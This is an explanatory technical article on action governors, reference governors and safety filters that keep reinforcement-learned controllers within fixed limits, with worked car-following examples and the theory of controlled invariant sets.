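# Action governors, reference governors and safety filters for learned controllers

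## Controllers, limits and add-on safety modules

Action governors, reference governors and safety filters are modules that engineers add to a control system to keep a machine within fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead or a maximum motor torque. Safety filters, including action governors, correct the controller's command before it reaches the machine. Reference governors correct the target given to the controller. None of these modules changes the controller itself, which makes them attractive for learned controllers, because these can perform very well but be extremely hard to prove safe.

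### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, x, is the set of numbers that describe it now and, together with future inputs, determine its future behaviour. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are often enough. At each time step, a controller reads the state and outputs an action u (the control signal), such as an acceleration command. The action changes the state, the controller reads the new state, and the loop repeats.

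Most controllers also take a reference r, or setpoint, which is the value they should bring the plant to. It may come from a person or another program. *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) describes how car makers stack controllers in layers. The driver's commands enter at the top, and each layer passes setpoints to the one below it.

Influences that no sensor measures, such as a gust of wind, go into a disturbance w. Engineers do not know w, but they assume that it stays within a known bounded set, and they often put the errors of their model into the same term. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, write the plant in one line:

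x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here t counts time steps, and the function f gives the next state from the current state, the action and the disturbance. Counting in steps suits a digital computer, which computes an action, holds it for a fraction of a second and then computes the next one.

### Learned policies

A policy, or feedback controller, is a rule that turns the state, and the reference if there is one, into an action. A classical policy can be a single line of algebra. For a learned policy, an algorithm fits the parameters, often the weights of a neural network, to data.

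In reinforcement learning the data come from trial and error. The algorithm tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. The classic Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the long-run reward of taking action u in state x. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never try most of the others. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action from the whole range with a small probability ε.

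Random action is dangerous because it ignores the plant's current state, so a car that learns this way will sometimes accelerate towards the car in front. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the car learns from the collision only after it has happened. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant.

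### Limits at every step, and weaker substitutes

The constraints that governors enforce are limits that must hold at every time step. Fang and colleagues write a constraint as (x(t), u(t)) ∈ C for all t, where C is the set of allowed pairs of state and action. A constraint can restrict the state, as a minimum gap does, or the action, as a motor's maximum output does.

Reinforcement learning more commonly puts the limit into the reward, by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Fang and colleagues object that the policy must then violate the limit during training to learn from the penalty. They add that violations can continue after training, because the estimated Q-values contain errors and because a policy that maximises expected reward may still accept a small chance of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that driving closer adds 1 point to the reward, that a collision subtracts 1,000,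 and that driving closer causes a collision once in 2,000 times. The expected loss from collisions is half a point, so the policy with the highest expected reward drives closer. A larger penalty lowers the collision risk that the policy will accept, but not to zero. The penalty weights are also hard to choose. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that rewards shaped for safety can change performance in unintended ways.

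A second substitute limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour. The designer assigns it a cost c(x, u) and requires the expected total cost over a run to stay below a budget d. A policy that fails badly on one drive in a thousand and behaves perfectly on the rest can meet that requirement.

Soft constraints are a more defensible compromise. The designer allows the limit to be violated by an amount ε and penalizes ε in the objective. In convex problems, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a large enough linear penalty gives exactly the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists, so the limit is violated only when no solution could satisfy it. This is useful when a large disturbance makes the hard-constrained problem unsolvable, because the controller fails gracefully. Governors are designed to prevent violations, but they require a model of the plant and a bound on the disturbance,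 which a penalty does not.

### The car-following model

A standard small example comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*. One car follows another on a motorway under adaptive cruise control. The state has two numbers: the gap Δs in metres, and the relative speed Δv in metres per second, which is the leading car's speed minus the following car's and is therefore negative when the gap is closing. The action u is the following car's acceleration. With a time step of 0.25 s the model reads:

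Δs(t+1) = Δs(t) + 0.25 Δv(t) − 0.03125 u(t)

Δv(t+1) = Δv(t) − 0.25 u(t)

The gap must never fall below 2 m, and the acceleration must stay between −2 and 2 m/s², which allows only gentle braking. Li and colleagues chose these limits for passenger comfort as well as to avoid a collision. The model has no disturbance term, so it assumes that the leading car holds its speed. If the leading car braked, its deceleration would enter the model as the disturbance w.

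The nominal controller, the one that a governor will supervise, is a linear formula:

u = k₁(Δs − r) + k₂Δv

where r is the desired gap. The two gains come from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard recipe that balances tracking error against control effort. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, k₁ is about 0.61 and k₂ about 1.12.

In the test, the following car starts 18 m behind the leading car, closing at 4 m/s, with a desired gap of 2.5 m. The formula's first command is an acceleration of about 5 m/s², two and a half times the limit, even though the car is already catching up. Clipping the command to 2 m/s² would respect the limit on the action but would not ensure that the car keeps its distance.

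### A legal state can already be too late

A safety check that waits until the present state reaches a limit steps in too late, and this problem shapes the whole subject. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car breaks no limit because it has not yet hit the wall, but a crash is already certain.

The car-following model shows the same thing at ordinary speeds. If the following car is 5 m behind the leading car and closing at 4 m/s, the gap is 3 m above the legal minimum of 2 m. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 0.5 m/s at each step, so the cars need eight steps (two seconds) to match speeds, and the gap shrinks by 4 m in that time. The gap is 2.00 m after four steps, 1.56 m after five and 1.00 m after eight. No allowed sequence of actions does better. Checking the next state helps little more than checking the present one,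 because even full acceleration from the same starting point leaves a legal gap of 3.94 m one step later.

At a closing speed of 4 m/s, braking suffices only if the gap is at least 6 m. Suppose a learning algorithm is in control at 6.2 m and randomly picks full acceleration for a single step of a quarter of a second. The gap falls to 5.14 m and the closing speed rises to 4.5 m/s. Full braking from there ends with the cars 8 cm apart. That one exploratory step has made the violation unavoidable, but the violation occurs only a second later, when the car is already braking as hard as it is allowed to. A penalty applied at that moment is assigned to braking, which did not cause the violation, and the algorithm needs further updates to propagate the penalty back to the step that did.

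Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, meaning all states that meet the limits now, from the safe set, the subset from which the system can keep meeting them for ever. Every governor and filter relies on some description of a safe set. Engineers may compute it in advance, or the module may simulate an escape manoeuvre at each step to test whether a state is in the set.

### Two places to intervene

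Signals run through the loop in a fixed order, which leaves two openings for a module:

r(t) → *reference governor* → v(t) → controller → u₁(t) → *action governor* → u(t) → plant

A reference governor sits before the controller and replaces the desired setpoint r with a modified setpoint v, while an action governor sits after the controller and replaces the proposed action u₁ with a safe action u. A system normally has one or the other. In Li and colleagues' test, an action governor would leave the desired gap at 2.5 m and cut the first command from 5 to 2 m/s². A reference governor would give the controller a larger desired gap, roughly 7 m or more, so that the controller's formula produced an allowed command. It would then lower the setpoint as the car settled.

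The choice between the two matters for learned controllers because a reference governor's design depends on the controller. It predicts how the plant and the controller will behave together, and the usual theory requires that closed loop to be stable, linear and time-invariant. An action governor needs a model of the plant only, so the controller can be nonlinear, vary with time and keep learning without anyone having to redesign the governor. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) shows that when a reference governor's prediction model changes during operation, a reference that was admissible one step earlier may no longer be admissible.

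The names vary between fields. "Safety filter" covers any module between the controller and the plant, which Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance. They treat reference governors as a related but separate approach, because a reference governor does not modify the control signal itself.

### Why not redesign the controller?

An engineer could build the limits into the controller from the start. The best-known method, model predictive control, plans a sequence of future actions at every step, subject to the limits, and applies the first one. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, explain why practitioners often prefer an add-on module. A company may already have a controller that works well for small signals and breaks a limit only after a large change of setpoint. It may have spent years tuning that controller and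 perhaps certified it, and replacing it would put that work at risk. Planning at every step also takes computing power, which is limited in cars.

The main reason to add a safety module to a learned policy is that the module is easier to verify. Proving properties of a large neural network is difficult, and the proof no longer applies once the network is retrained. The module is simpler and has no performance objective, and its proof holds for any policy it is used with.

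The proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Hobbs and colleagues note that the module adds hardware and software that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and gives attackers a larger target. They advise leaving it out if a simple controller, or one that engineers can verify exhaustively, meets the requirements.

### From saturating actuators to learned policies

The idea began with aircraft rather than learned controllers. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s, Petros Kapasouris, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein were working on saturation, which occurs when a controller commands more than an actuator can deliver. Many controllers add up past errors, and that sum keeps growing during saturation, so the plant later overshoots badly. With several actuators, clipping each signal separately can also change the direction of the command. If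 each actuator's limit is 1, for example, a command of (3, 1.1) becomes (1, 1).

*Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) described an "Error Governor" inside the loop that scaled down the error signal just enough to prevent saturation and left small signals unchanged. A few months later, *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) moved the correction in front of the loop for plants that are unstable without control, and called it a "Reference Governor". Because a module outside the loop cannot stop a disturbance from driving the actuators to their limits, the paper also proposed keeping part of the actuators' range in reserve.

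In 1991 Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan developed the theory of the sets that later reference governors use. In 1994 and 1995 they and Ilya Kolmanovsky published discrete-time reference governors. The earliest of these multiplied the reference by a factor between 0 and 1. It could oscillate, as Garone and colleagues recount, and researchers replaced it with a version that moves step by step from the previous reference towards the desired one.

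Supervision of learned policies grew partly out of this work. Uroš Kalabić, who had written his doctoral thesis on reference governors at the University of Michigan, presented a method for safe reinforcement learning with Z. Li and T. Chu at the 2018 American Control Conference. The method used a set of admissible states to supervise the learner's actions. Nan Li's group at Michigan introduced the action governor in 2020 and cited that method as a forerunner. Ford funded the group's work, and two Ford engineers were co-authors. The first version of the action governor handled linear plants without disturbances. A later one covered plants whose linear law differs from region to region, and Fang and colleagues then stated the theory for general discrete-time plants with bounded disturbances.

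## Safe sets: the states from which the limits can still be kept

To compute a safe set, engineers look for a region of states that the plant never has to leave.

### Controlled invariant sets and the stopping distance

A set S of states is controlled invariant if every state in S has at least one allowed action that keeps the next state in S. *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor* (2023) puts the condition for a plant with disturbances in one line:

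x ∈ S implies that some u ∈ U satisfies f(x, u, W) ⊂ S

Here U is the set of allowed actions, W is the set of possible disturbances, and f(x, u, W) is the set of next states that disturbances in W could produce. A set with this property is called robust controlled invariant. The action may depend on the state but not on the disturbance, which is unknown when the controller acts. If every state in S also meets the constraints, a plant that starts in S can meet them forever, because there is always an allowed action that keeps the next state in S whatever the disturbance.

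The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so there is always a largest one. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that a controller that keeps the limits forever can only use actions that lead into this largest set. A filter based on this set therefore blocks only actions after which the limits can't be kept forever. A filter based on a smaller controlled invariant set is just as safe but interferes more.

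For the car-following model the largest set follows from a stopping distance. If the gap is closing at c metres per second, full braking at 2 m/s² takes c/2 seconds to match the speeds, and the gap shrinks by c²/4 metres in that time. A closing car therefore keeps the 2 m limit only if

Δs ≥ 2 + Δv²/4

The gap must be at least 6 m at a closing speed of 4 m/s, 27 m at 10 m/s and 102 m at 20 m/s, or 2 m if it is not closing. The set is controlled invariant because a step of full braking lowers both sides of the inequality by the same amount.

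Sampling shifts the boundary slightly, because the formula requires a 2 m gap at every instant and the model checks the gap only four times a second. At 4 m/s the speeds match exactly at a check, so the boundary does not move. At 4.25 m/s they match halfway between two checks, and the sampled boundary is 6.50 m instead of 6.52 m. The difference is at most 1.6 cm here, but this maximum grows with the square of the interval between checks and would reach 25 cm with an interval of one second.

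### Sets that depend on a controller

A set is positively invariant under a fixed controller if, from any state in the set, the controller's action keeps the next state in the set. The car's safe set is positively invariant under full braking but not under a controller that holds the speed constant. With constant speed, a car 6 m behind and closing at 4 m/s would be only 5 m behind one step later, a metre less than the gap required at that closing speed.

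Fang and colleagues use returnability, a weaker property than positive invariance. They consider pairs of a state x and a constant reference v, with a fixed nominal controller that tracks v. A set of these pairs is returnable if, starting from any pair in the set, the controller never breaks a constraint, whatever the disturbance, and the pair is back in the set at some later step. If the pair is always back at the next step, the set is positively invariant. The safety condition has to cover the whole trajectory because the plant may spend many steps outside the set.

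For example, take a small positively invariant region around a 20 m gap with matched speeds, and add the single state of a 30 m gap closing at 4 m/s. From that added state, with a desired gap of 20 m, the car under its linear controller leaves the set at once, because the states in between are not in the set. It later enters the region without having exceeded any limit. Returnable sets can be simpler to store than positively invariant sets, and they are available for some systems where positively invariant sets are hard to design.

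### Working backwards from the forbidden states

Few plants have a safe set that fits in one formula. For linear plants without disturbances, Li and colleagues compute the opposite of the safe set, the "unrecoverable" states from which a violation is certain. They start with the set X₀ of forbidden states, add every state from which all allowed actions lead into the current set, and repeat:

Xₖ = X₀ ∪ {x : Ax + Bu ∈ Xₖ₋₁ for every u ∈ U}

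The matrices A and B describe how the state and the action determine the next state. A state belongs to Xₖ exactly when every sequence of actions enters the forbidden set within k steps. The proof is by induction. If x is in Xₖ, either x is forbidden or every first action leads into Xₖ₋₁, from which every sequence of actions reaches a forbidden state within k − 1 steps. The converse works the same way. The sets can only grow from round to round, and the safe set consists of all states outside their union, X∞.

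In the car-following model, X₀ contains all states with a gap below 2 m. The table shows the smallest gap outside Xₖ.

| Rounds k | Closing at 4 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 | 3.75 m | 6.75 m |
| 4 | 5.00 m | 11.00 m |
| 6 | 5.75 m | 14.75 m |
| 8 | 6.00 m | 18.00 m |
| 10 | 6.00 m | 20.75 m |
| 20 | 6.00 m | 27.00 m |

Round k adds one straight line to the boundary, the tangent to the parabola 2 + c²/4 at a closing speed of k/2 m/s. The boundary at 4 m/s is therefore final after the eighth round, and at 10 m/s after the twentieth. A car 5 m behind and closing at 4 m/s joins the unrecoverable set in round five, which is consistent with its gap first dropping below 2 m at the fifth step even under full braking.

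### Adding and subtracting sets

Computing the states from which every action leads into a set uses two operations. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B contains every sum of an element of A and an element of B, so [0, 4] ⊕ [−1, 1] = [−1, 5]. The Pontryagin difference A ~ B contains every point that stays in A no matter which element of B is added to it, so [0, 4] ~ [−1, 1] = [1, 3].

Let BU be the set of all shifts that the allowed actions can cause. Every action leads from x into Xₖ₋₁ exactly when Ax lies in Xₖ₋₁ ~ BU. In the car-following model, an action can change the next gap by at most 0.0625 m in either direction. Shrinking the forbidden region "below 2 m" by this margin gives "below 1.9375 m". If the gap would fall below 1.9375 m at constant speed, no action can keep it at 2 m or more. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the gap shrinks by a metre per step, so every present gap below 2.9375 m counts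 as unrecoverable after the first round.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the recursion to bounded disturbances. The recursion first enlarges the forbidden region by the full range of effects the disturbance can have, then shrinks it by the full range of effects the action can have. It uses this order because the controller commits to an action first, and the worst disturbance may follow.

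Computers handle these operations well when the sets are polytopes, regions described by finitely many linear inequalities. A polytope remains a polytope after a Minkowski sum, a Pontryagin difference or a linear map. Li and colleagues prove that, in the linear problem without disturbances, every Xₖ is a finite union of polytopes if A is invertible and the forbidden and action sets are polytopes. A is normally invertible in models that come from sampling a continuous motion.

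Shaving the pieces of a union separately can give the wrong answer. The intervals [0, 2] and [2, 4] together make [0, 4], and subtracting [−1, 1] from that leaves [1, 3], but subtracting it from each piece leaves only the points 1 and 3. The algorithm therefore fills the holes in the union, shaves the filled shape, and then cuts out the holes with a margin around them. For the union of [0, 2] and [3, 6], the filled shape [0, 6] shaves down to [1, 5], and the hole between 2 and 3 grows to the open interval from 1 to 4. Cutting it out leaves the point 1 and the interval [4, 5].

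### Shrinking the allowed set instead

The same search can run on the allowed states. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for plants whose dynamics are a linear map plus a constant, with different coefficients in different regions. One example is a spring that softens when stretched beyond 1.75 m.

They begin with the set χ₀ of all states that meet the constraints. Each round has two parts:

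Λₖ = {(x, u) : x ∈ χₖ, u is allowed at x, and the next state is in χₖ for every disturbance}

χₖ₊₁ = Proj Λₖ

The projection, Proj, drops the action and keeps the state, so a state stays in the set if at least one action is paired with it. In the car-following model, a gap of 2.95 m closing at 4 m/s stays in after the first round because any braking between 1.6 and 2 m/s² leaves an allowed gap. At the same closing speed, a gap of 2.90 m is removed because it would need braking of 3.2 m/s², which exceeds the 2 m/s² limit. Without disturbances, χₖ is the complement of Xₖ.

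The new version also covers uncertain parameters, such as a mass between 0.5 and 1.5 kg. Because of how the next state depends on these parameters, checking their extreme combinations is enough. However, χₖ is a union of polyhedra, and the algorithm requires a single polyhedron to contain the next state for all disturbances. If the safe region consists of the adjoining pieces [0, 2] and [2, 4], and the disturbance could put the next state anywhere in [1, 3], the algorithm rejects the action although it is safe. The computed set can therefore be smaller than the largest safe set, by an amount that depends on how the designer divided the region.

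### Does the limit contain a safe action?

Even if the recursion ran for ever, a gap in the argument would remain. A state that survives every round has, for each k, an action that works for k rounds, but this could be a different action for each k. The governor has to pick one action now, and it needs one that works for all k. Li and colleagues state the requirement as a condition on projections:

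Proj(⋂ₖ Λₖ) = ⋂ₖ χₖ

The left side contains the states with a single action that survives all rounds. The right side contains the states where some action survives each round, though it may be a different action each time. The left side always lies within the right but can be smaller. For example, suppose the actions that survive k rounds at some state are those with 0 < u < 1/k. That state belongs only to the right side, because every k leaves some action but no action survives for all k.

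The problem does not arise when the sets are compact, which here means closed and bounded. Nested nonempty compact sets always have a point in common, as the closed intervals 0 ≤ u ≤ 1/k all contain zero. The projection condition therefore holds if the sets Λₖ are nonempty and compact from some round onwards. This is the case for many plants with a continuous law and compact sets of states, actions and disturbances. A piecewise law that jumps at the border between two regions needs a separate check.

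The 2020 proof handles the same difficulty with a lemma that Li and colleagues state for an arbitrary set of actions, which is too general. If Xₖ is the interval from −k to k and the actions can put the next state anywhere on the line, then every action leads into the union of the Xₖ, but no single Xₖ contains all the possible next states. The recursion would never add the current state, even though it has no safe action. In the paper's setting, the lemma holds as long as the action set is bounded, because the forbidden set is open (a gap of exactly 2 m is legal) and growing open sets that together cover a compact set must cover it after finitely many rounds.

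The 2021 paper by Li and colleagues states the corresponding results with disturbances but omits the proofs, saying that they follow the steps of the 2020 paper. This is true when the forbidden set is open and the action set is compact.

### Stopping after k rounds

In practice the engineer always stops the computation early, after some number of rounds k, and compactness does not guarantee that the set computed by then is the true safe set. The computed set is generally larger, because it contains every state from which the limits can be kept for k steps, including some from which they cannot be kept for k + 1.

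Suppose the car's governor uses ten rounds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it then accepts any gap of at least 20.75 m, although the true minimum is 27 m. If the car starts at 21 m and brakes fully, it keeps the limit for exactly ten steps, after which the gap is 2.25 m and still closing at 5 m/s. One step later the gap is 1.06 m, and soon afterwards the cars collide. The governor's optimisation already fails at the first step. Full braking would leave the car 18.56 m behind and closing at 9.5 m/s, and the ten-round set requires a gap of at least 19.5 m at that speed, so no allowed action satisfies the governor.

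If a round changes nothing, the recursion has converged and the problem disappears. *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints* gives a second sufficient condition in Proposition 5. Let R be the set of states that the plant can reach from the origin, and assume that zero is an allowed action. If every state in R that lies in X∞ also lies in Xₖ, a governor that uses Xₖ always has a solution, provided that the plant starts in R and outside Xₖ. The recursion may therefore still be wrong about some states, as long as the plant cannot reach them from the origin.

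The condition is hard to check because it refers to X∞, which the engineer has not computed. It is also no use for the car-following model. Given enough time, that model can reach any combination of gap and relative speed, so R is the whole plane and the condition amounts to full convergence. Adding a constraint on the closing speed is more useful. With a limit of 20 m/s, forty rounds are enough to determine whether each relevant state is safe.

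Published designs often just choose a value for k. The 2021 cruise-control study by Li and colleagues uses k = 10 with a time step of 0.5 s, which covers five seconds. The 2022 study by Li and colleagues uses k = 60 with a time step of 0.1 s, which covers six seconds. Both say that k should be sufficiently large, but neither reports a test of convergence. Their simulations showed no violations under the governor, which is consistent with the sets having converged, but a finite number of runs cannot prove that they did.

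### Growing a set from the inside

Dimitri Bertsekas first published the shrinking recursion in 1972. Rungger and Tabuada explain that its sets come arbitrarily close to the largest robust controlled invariant set but are generally not invariant themselves, so an engineer cannot derive a safe controller from them. For some plants, including many linear ones with polytopic constraints, the recursion never finishes.

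The alternative is to start with a small set that is known to be controlled invariant and to enlarge it, by adding the states from which some action leads into it. Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, illustrate this outward recursion on a plant with a single number as its state. With suitable numbers, their example reads:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 3, |d| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 4

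The largest robust controlled invariant set is the interval from −2 to 2. At x = 2, the action −3 brings the next state to 1, and the disturbance d can push it back up to 2 but no further. The recursion can work inwards from the limit |x| ≤ 4, which gives |x| ≤ 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, none of which is invariant. It can also work outwards from |x| ≤ 1, which gives |x| ≤ 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Neither sequence reaches 2, but every outward interval is invariant, so the engineer can stop the outward recursion at any round and have a valid safe set.

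If the outward recursion starts from the wrong set, it can stop growing before it reaches the largest safe set. For x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |d| ≤ 1, the recursion never enlarges the invariant interval from −1 to 1, but it expands the interval from −1.1 to 1.1 until it fills the allowed range. Liu and Ozay prove that, for linear plants with compact, convex sets, if the starting set lies strictly inside one of the later sets, the sequence converges to the largest safe set and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. A linear program can check this condition when the sets are polytopes.

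Rungger and Tabuada offer two other remedies for controllable linear plants. The first is to assume a slightly larger disturbance than the real one. The inward recursion then reaches an invariant set after finitely many rounds, but the set is somewhat smaller. The second is to let the plant exceed its state and action limits by a small amount, which the engineer can make as small as desired by computing for longer. The first seems better for a limit that prevents collisions, and the second for one that keeps passengers comfortable.

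The same issue arises with nonlinear plants. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) uses a graph algorithm to find outer approximations, but calls them "not very useful" for control because they are not invariant. It adds a second algorithm that grows an invariant set from the inside.

### Plants with finitely many states

If the plant has finitely many states, references and disturbances, a computer can go through them one by one. The algorithm of Fang and colleagues sorts pairs of state and reference into safe, unsafe and undecided. At first the safe group contains only a small positively invariant set, for instance the steady states that meet the constraints. The algorithm then picks one undecided pair after another and asks what the nominal controller does there:

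- If its action breaks a constraint, the pair is unsafe.
- If every disturbance leads to a safe pair, the pair is safe.
- If some disturbance leads to an unsafe pair, the pair is unsafe.
- In all other cases the pair stays undecided for now.

Every pair in the safe group reaches the starting set in finitely many steps without a violation, and stays there. Any set that contains the starting set and lies within the safe group is therefore safe and returnable. Stopping the algorithm early gives a smaller set that is still safe, whereas stopping the shrinking recursion early can leave unsafe pairs in the set. Some pairs may never be decided, because the controller can cycle through legal states without reaching the starting set. The governor treats these pairs as unsafe. The algorithm also tests safety under only this one controller, so it can reject states that a different controller could keep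 within the limits.

Fang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a plant with two state variables, using a grid with a spacing of 0.5 for both variables and the reference. This gave about 520,000 state-reference pairs, each with 21 possible disturbances. The result closely matched the set that they had computed with polytopes for the same plant. The small differences came mainly from rounding each next state to the nearest grid point. This rounding also weakens the guarantee, which strictly holds for the grid and not for the plant. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, avoid this by counting every grid cell that the plant might enter as a possible next state. Because their recursion only removes cells from the allowed set, it always converges on a finite grid.

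### Why more dimensions make it hard

A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six. This growth, the "curse of dimensionality", affects every method that covers the state space with a grid. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the practical limit for one such method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, at fewer than six state variables. A car on a straight road is within that limit, but a robot arm with six joints has at least twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each.

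Polytopes need no grid, but the computation can still grow quickly because each round can split the set into more pieces. Rungger and Tabuada note that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so a longer guarantee can take far more computation than a short one. For linear plants with convex constraints, the maximal output admissible set, which comes from the theory of reference governors, is much easier to compute.

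Some systems have a structure that makes much larger grids feasible. In car following, a larger gap is never less safe than a smaller one at the same speeds. The computer therefore needs to store only the smallest safe gap for each combination of speeds, which it can find by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 points on each of three axes, it stores a million numbers instead of a billion. Sonmez and colleagues used this idea on a graphics processor to compute the safe set for a cruise-control model with three state variables (the gap and both cars' speeds) on a grid of 10¹⁴ cells in 7.94 s. For a version with five state variables, they handled 10¹¹ cells in 4.94 s. An earlier method that also exploits the ordering took 63 s for a million cells of the three-variable model and did not finish a billion cells within its 20-minute limit.

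The speed-up requires an ordering in which moving each state variable in one direction always makes the state safer. Steering around an obstacle has no such ordering, because the car can pass on the left or on the right.

For plants with many state variables and no helpful structure, the usual approach is to avoid computing a large set. Schoellig and colleagues describe predictive safety filters, which need only a small invariant set, such as the states close to standstill. At every time step, the filter searches for a short plan that leads into this set without breaking a limit. If it finds one, the present state is safe.

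## Action governors: correcting the control signal

At every time step, an action governor replaces the controller's proposed action u₁ with the closest action that keeps the next state in the safe set. Engineers compute the safe set in advance, so the governor only has to predict one step ahead.

### The optimisation at each step

For linear plants with disturbances, Li and colleagues gave the problem this form in 2021:

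choose u in U to minimise ‖u − u₁(t)‖²_S

subject to Ax(t) + Bu + Ew ∈ X_safe for every w in W

As before, U is the set of allowed actions and W is the set of possible disturbances. The matrix E describes how a disturbance enters the next state. For a nonlinear plant, f(x, u, w) replaces the linear expression. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the minimum distance is zero, so the governor passes the action on unchanged.

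The distance is weighted, with ‖d‖²_S = dᵀSd. The designer chooses the positive-definite matrix S to set how much a change to each actuator counts. Suppose two motors may draw at most 1 unit of power in total and the policy proposes 1 unit for each. With equal weights, the governor gives each motor 0.5. If a change to the first motor counts four times as much, the motors get 0.8 and 0.2. For a plant with a single action, such as the car's acceleration, S makes no difference.

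If the disturbance is additive, the condition holds for every w exactly when the undisturbed next state, Ax + Bu, lies in a smaller set. This set is the Pontryagin difference between the safe set and the set of possible disturbance effects.

### Why the limits hold

The proof uses two facts about the safe set, and both follow from how engineers construct it. Every state in X_safe meets the constraints. And from every state in X_safe, at least one allowed action keeps the next state in X_safe, whatever the disturbance. The rest is induction:

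1. Assume that x(t) is in X_safe.
2. By the second fact, at least one action satisfies the governor's condition, so the optimisation has a solution.
3. The governor applies that solution. The real disturbance is one of those in W, so x(t+1) is in X_safe.
4. By the first fact, x(t+1) meets the constraints, and the argument starts again from step 1 with t+1 in place of t.

A plant that starts in X_safe therefore never breaks a limit, and the governor always has a solution. The second property is called recursive feasibility.

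The proposed action u₁ does not appear in these four steps. It is used only to compute the distance, which ranks the safe actions but does not affect which actions are safe. The guarantee therefore holds for any policy, including one that chooses actions at random or one trained to crash the car.

The closest safe action exists if the forbidden set is open and the disturbance is additive, because the safe actions then form a closed set. It may not be unique. For a robot heading straight at an obstacle, swerving left and swerving right can be equally close to the proposed action. The proof works with either, but an implementation needs a rule for breaking ties.

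For piecewise linear plants, Li and colleagues (2022) show that any solution leads to a legal next state (Proposition 5) and that a solution exists if the projection condition on the recursion holds (Proposition 6). The corollary that combines these results cites Propositions 4 and 5, but it also depends on 6. The guarantee also assumes that the governor has access to the current state, that the model and the disturbance bound are correct, and that the set is controlled invariant. If the engineer stopped the recursion too early, the set may not be controlled invariant, and the proof that a solution exists then fails.

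### A correction worked by hand

In the car-following model, suppose the gap is 7 m, the cars are closing at 4 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration, u₁ = +2 m/s². The model predicts the next state:

Δs = 7 − 1 − 0.03125 × 2 = 5.94 m

Δv = −4 − 0.25 × 2 = −4.5 m/s

At a closing speed of 4.5 m/s, the safe set requires a gap of 2 + 4.5²/4 = 7.06 m. The next gap would be more than a metre shorter than that, so the action is unsafe even though the gap would be nearly 4 m above the legal minimum.

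To find the safe actions, put a general u into the same condition:

6 − 0.03125u ≥ 2 + (4 + 0.25u)²/4

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives u(u + 34) ≤ 0, which holds for u between −34 and 0. The car's actions are limited to the range −2 to 2, so the safe actions run from −2 to 0. The governor picks u = 0, the safe action closest to the proposal, and the car coasts.

Coasting brings the car to a gap of 6 m, closing at 4 m/s, which is on the boundary of the safe set. There the same calculation gives u² + 34u + 64 ≤ 0, or u between −32 and −2, so full braking is the only safe action left. Full braking keeps the car on the boundary, so it is again the only safe action at the next step. If the policy outputs full acceleration throughout, the car coasts for one step, brakes fully for eight, and ends up 2 m behind the leading car at the same speed.

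A governor that changes the control signal as little as possible will often take the plant to the edge of the safe set. In the 2020 cruise-control test by Li and colleagues, the car's trajectory runs along this boundary at times. That is fine if the leading car holds its speed, as the model assumes, but even slight braking would cause a violation. Including such braking in W shrinks the safe set, so the governor corrects earlier.

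### Choosing a side: mixed-integer programming

With one action, finding the closest safe value can be as simple as clipping a number to an interval. With several actions and a convex safe region, the task is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Obstacles make the task harder because the safe region around an obstacle is not convex. Two points on opposite sides of the obstacle are both safe, but the straight line between them passes through it.

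Li and colleagues handle this with a mixed-integer quadratic program, which adds variables that can only be 0 or 1. Their unrecoverable set is a union of polytopes, and a state lies outside a polytope if it is on the outer side of at least one face. Each face i of each polytope j therefore gets a binary variable δᵢⱼ and an inequality:

Gᵢⱼ(Ax + Bu) ≥ gᵢⱼ − M(1 − δᵢⱼ)

Here Gᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼ describe the face, and M is a very large number. If δᵢⱼ is 1, the last term vanishes and the next state has to be on the outer side of that face. If δᵢⱼ is 0, the right-hand side is so low that the inequality has no effect. The program also requires the δᵢⱼ of each polytope to add up to 1, so the binary variables select one face of each forbidden polytope, and the next state has to be on the outer side of that face.

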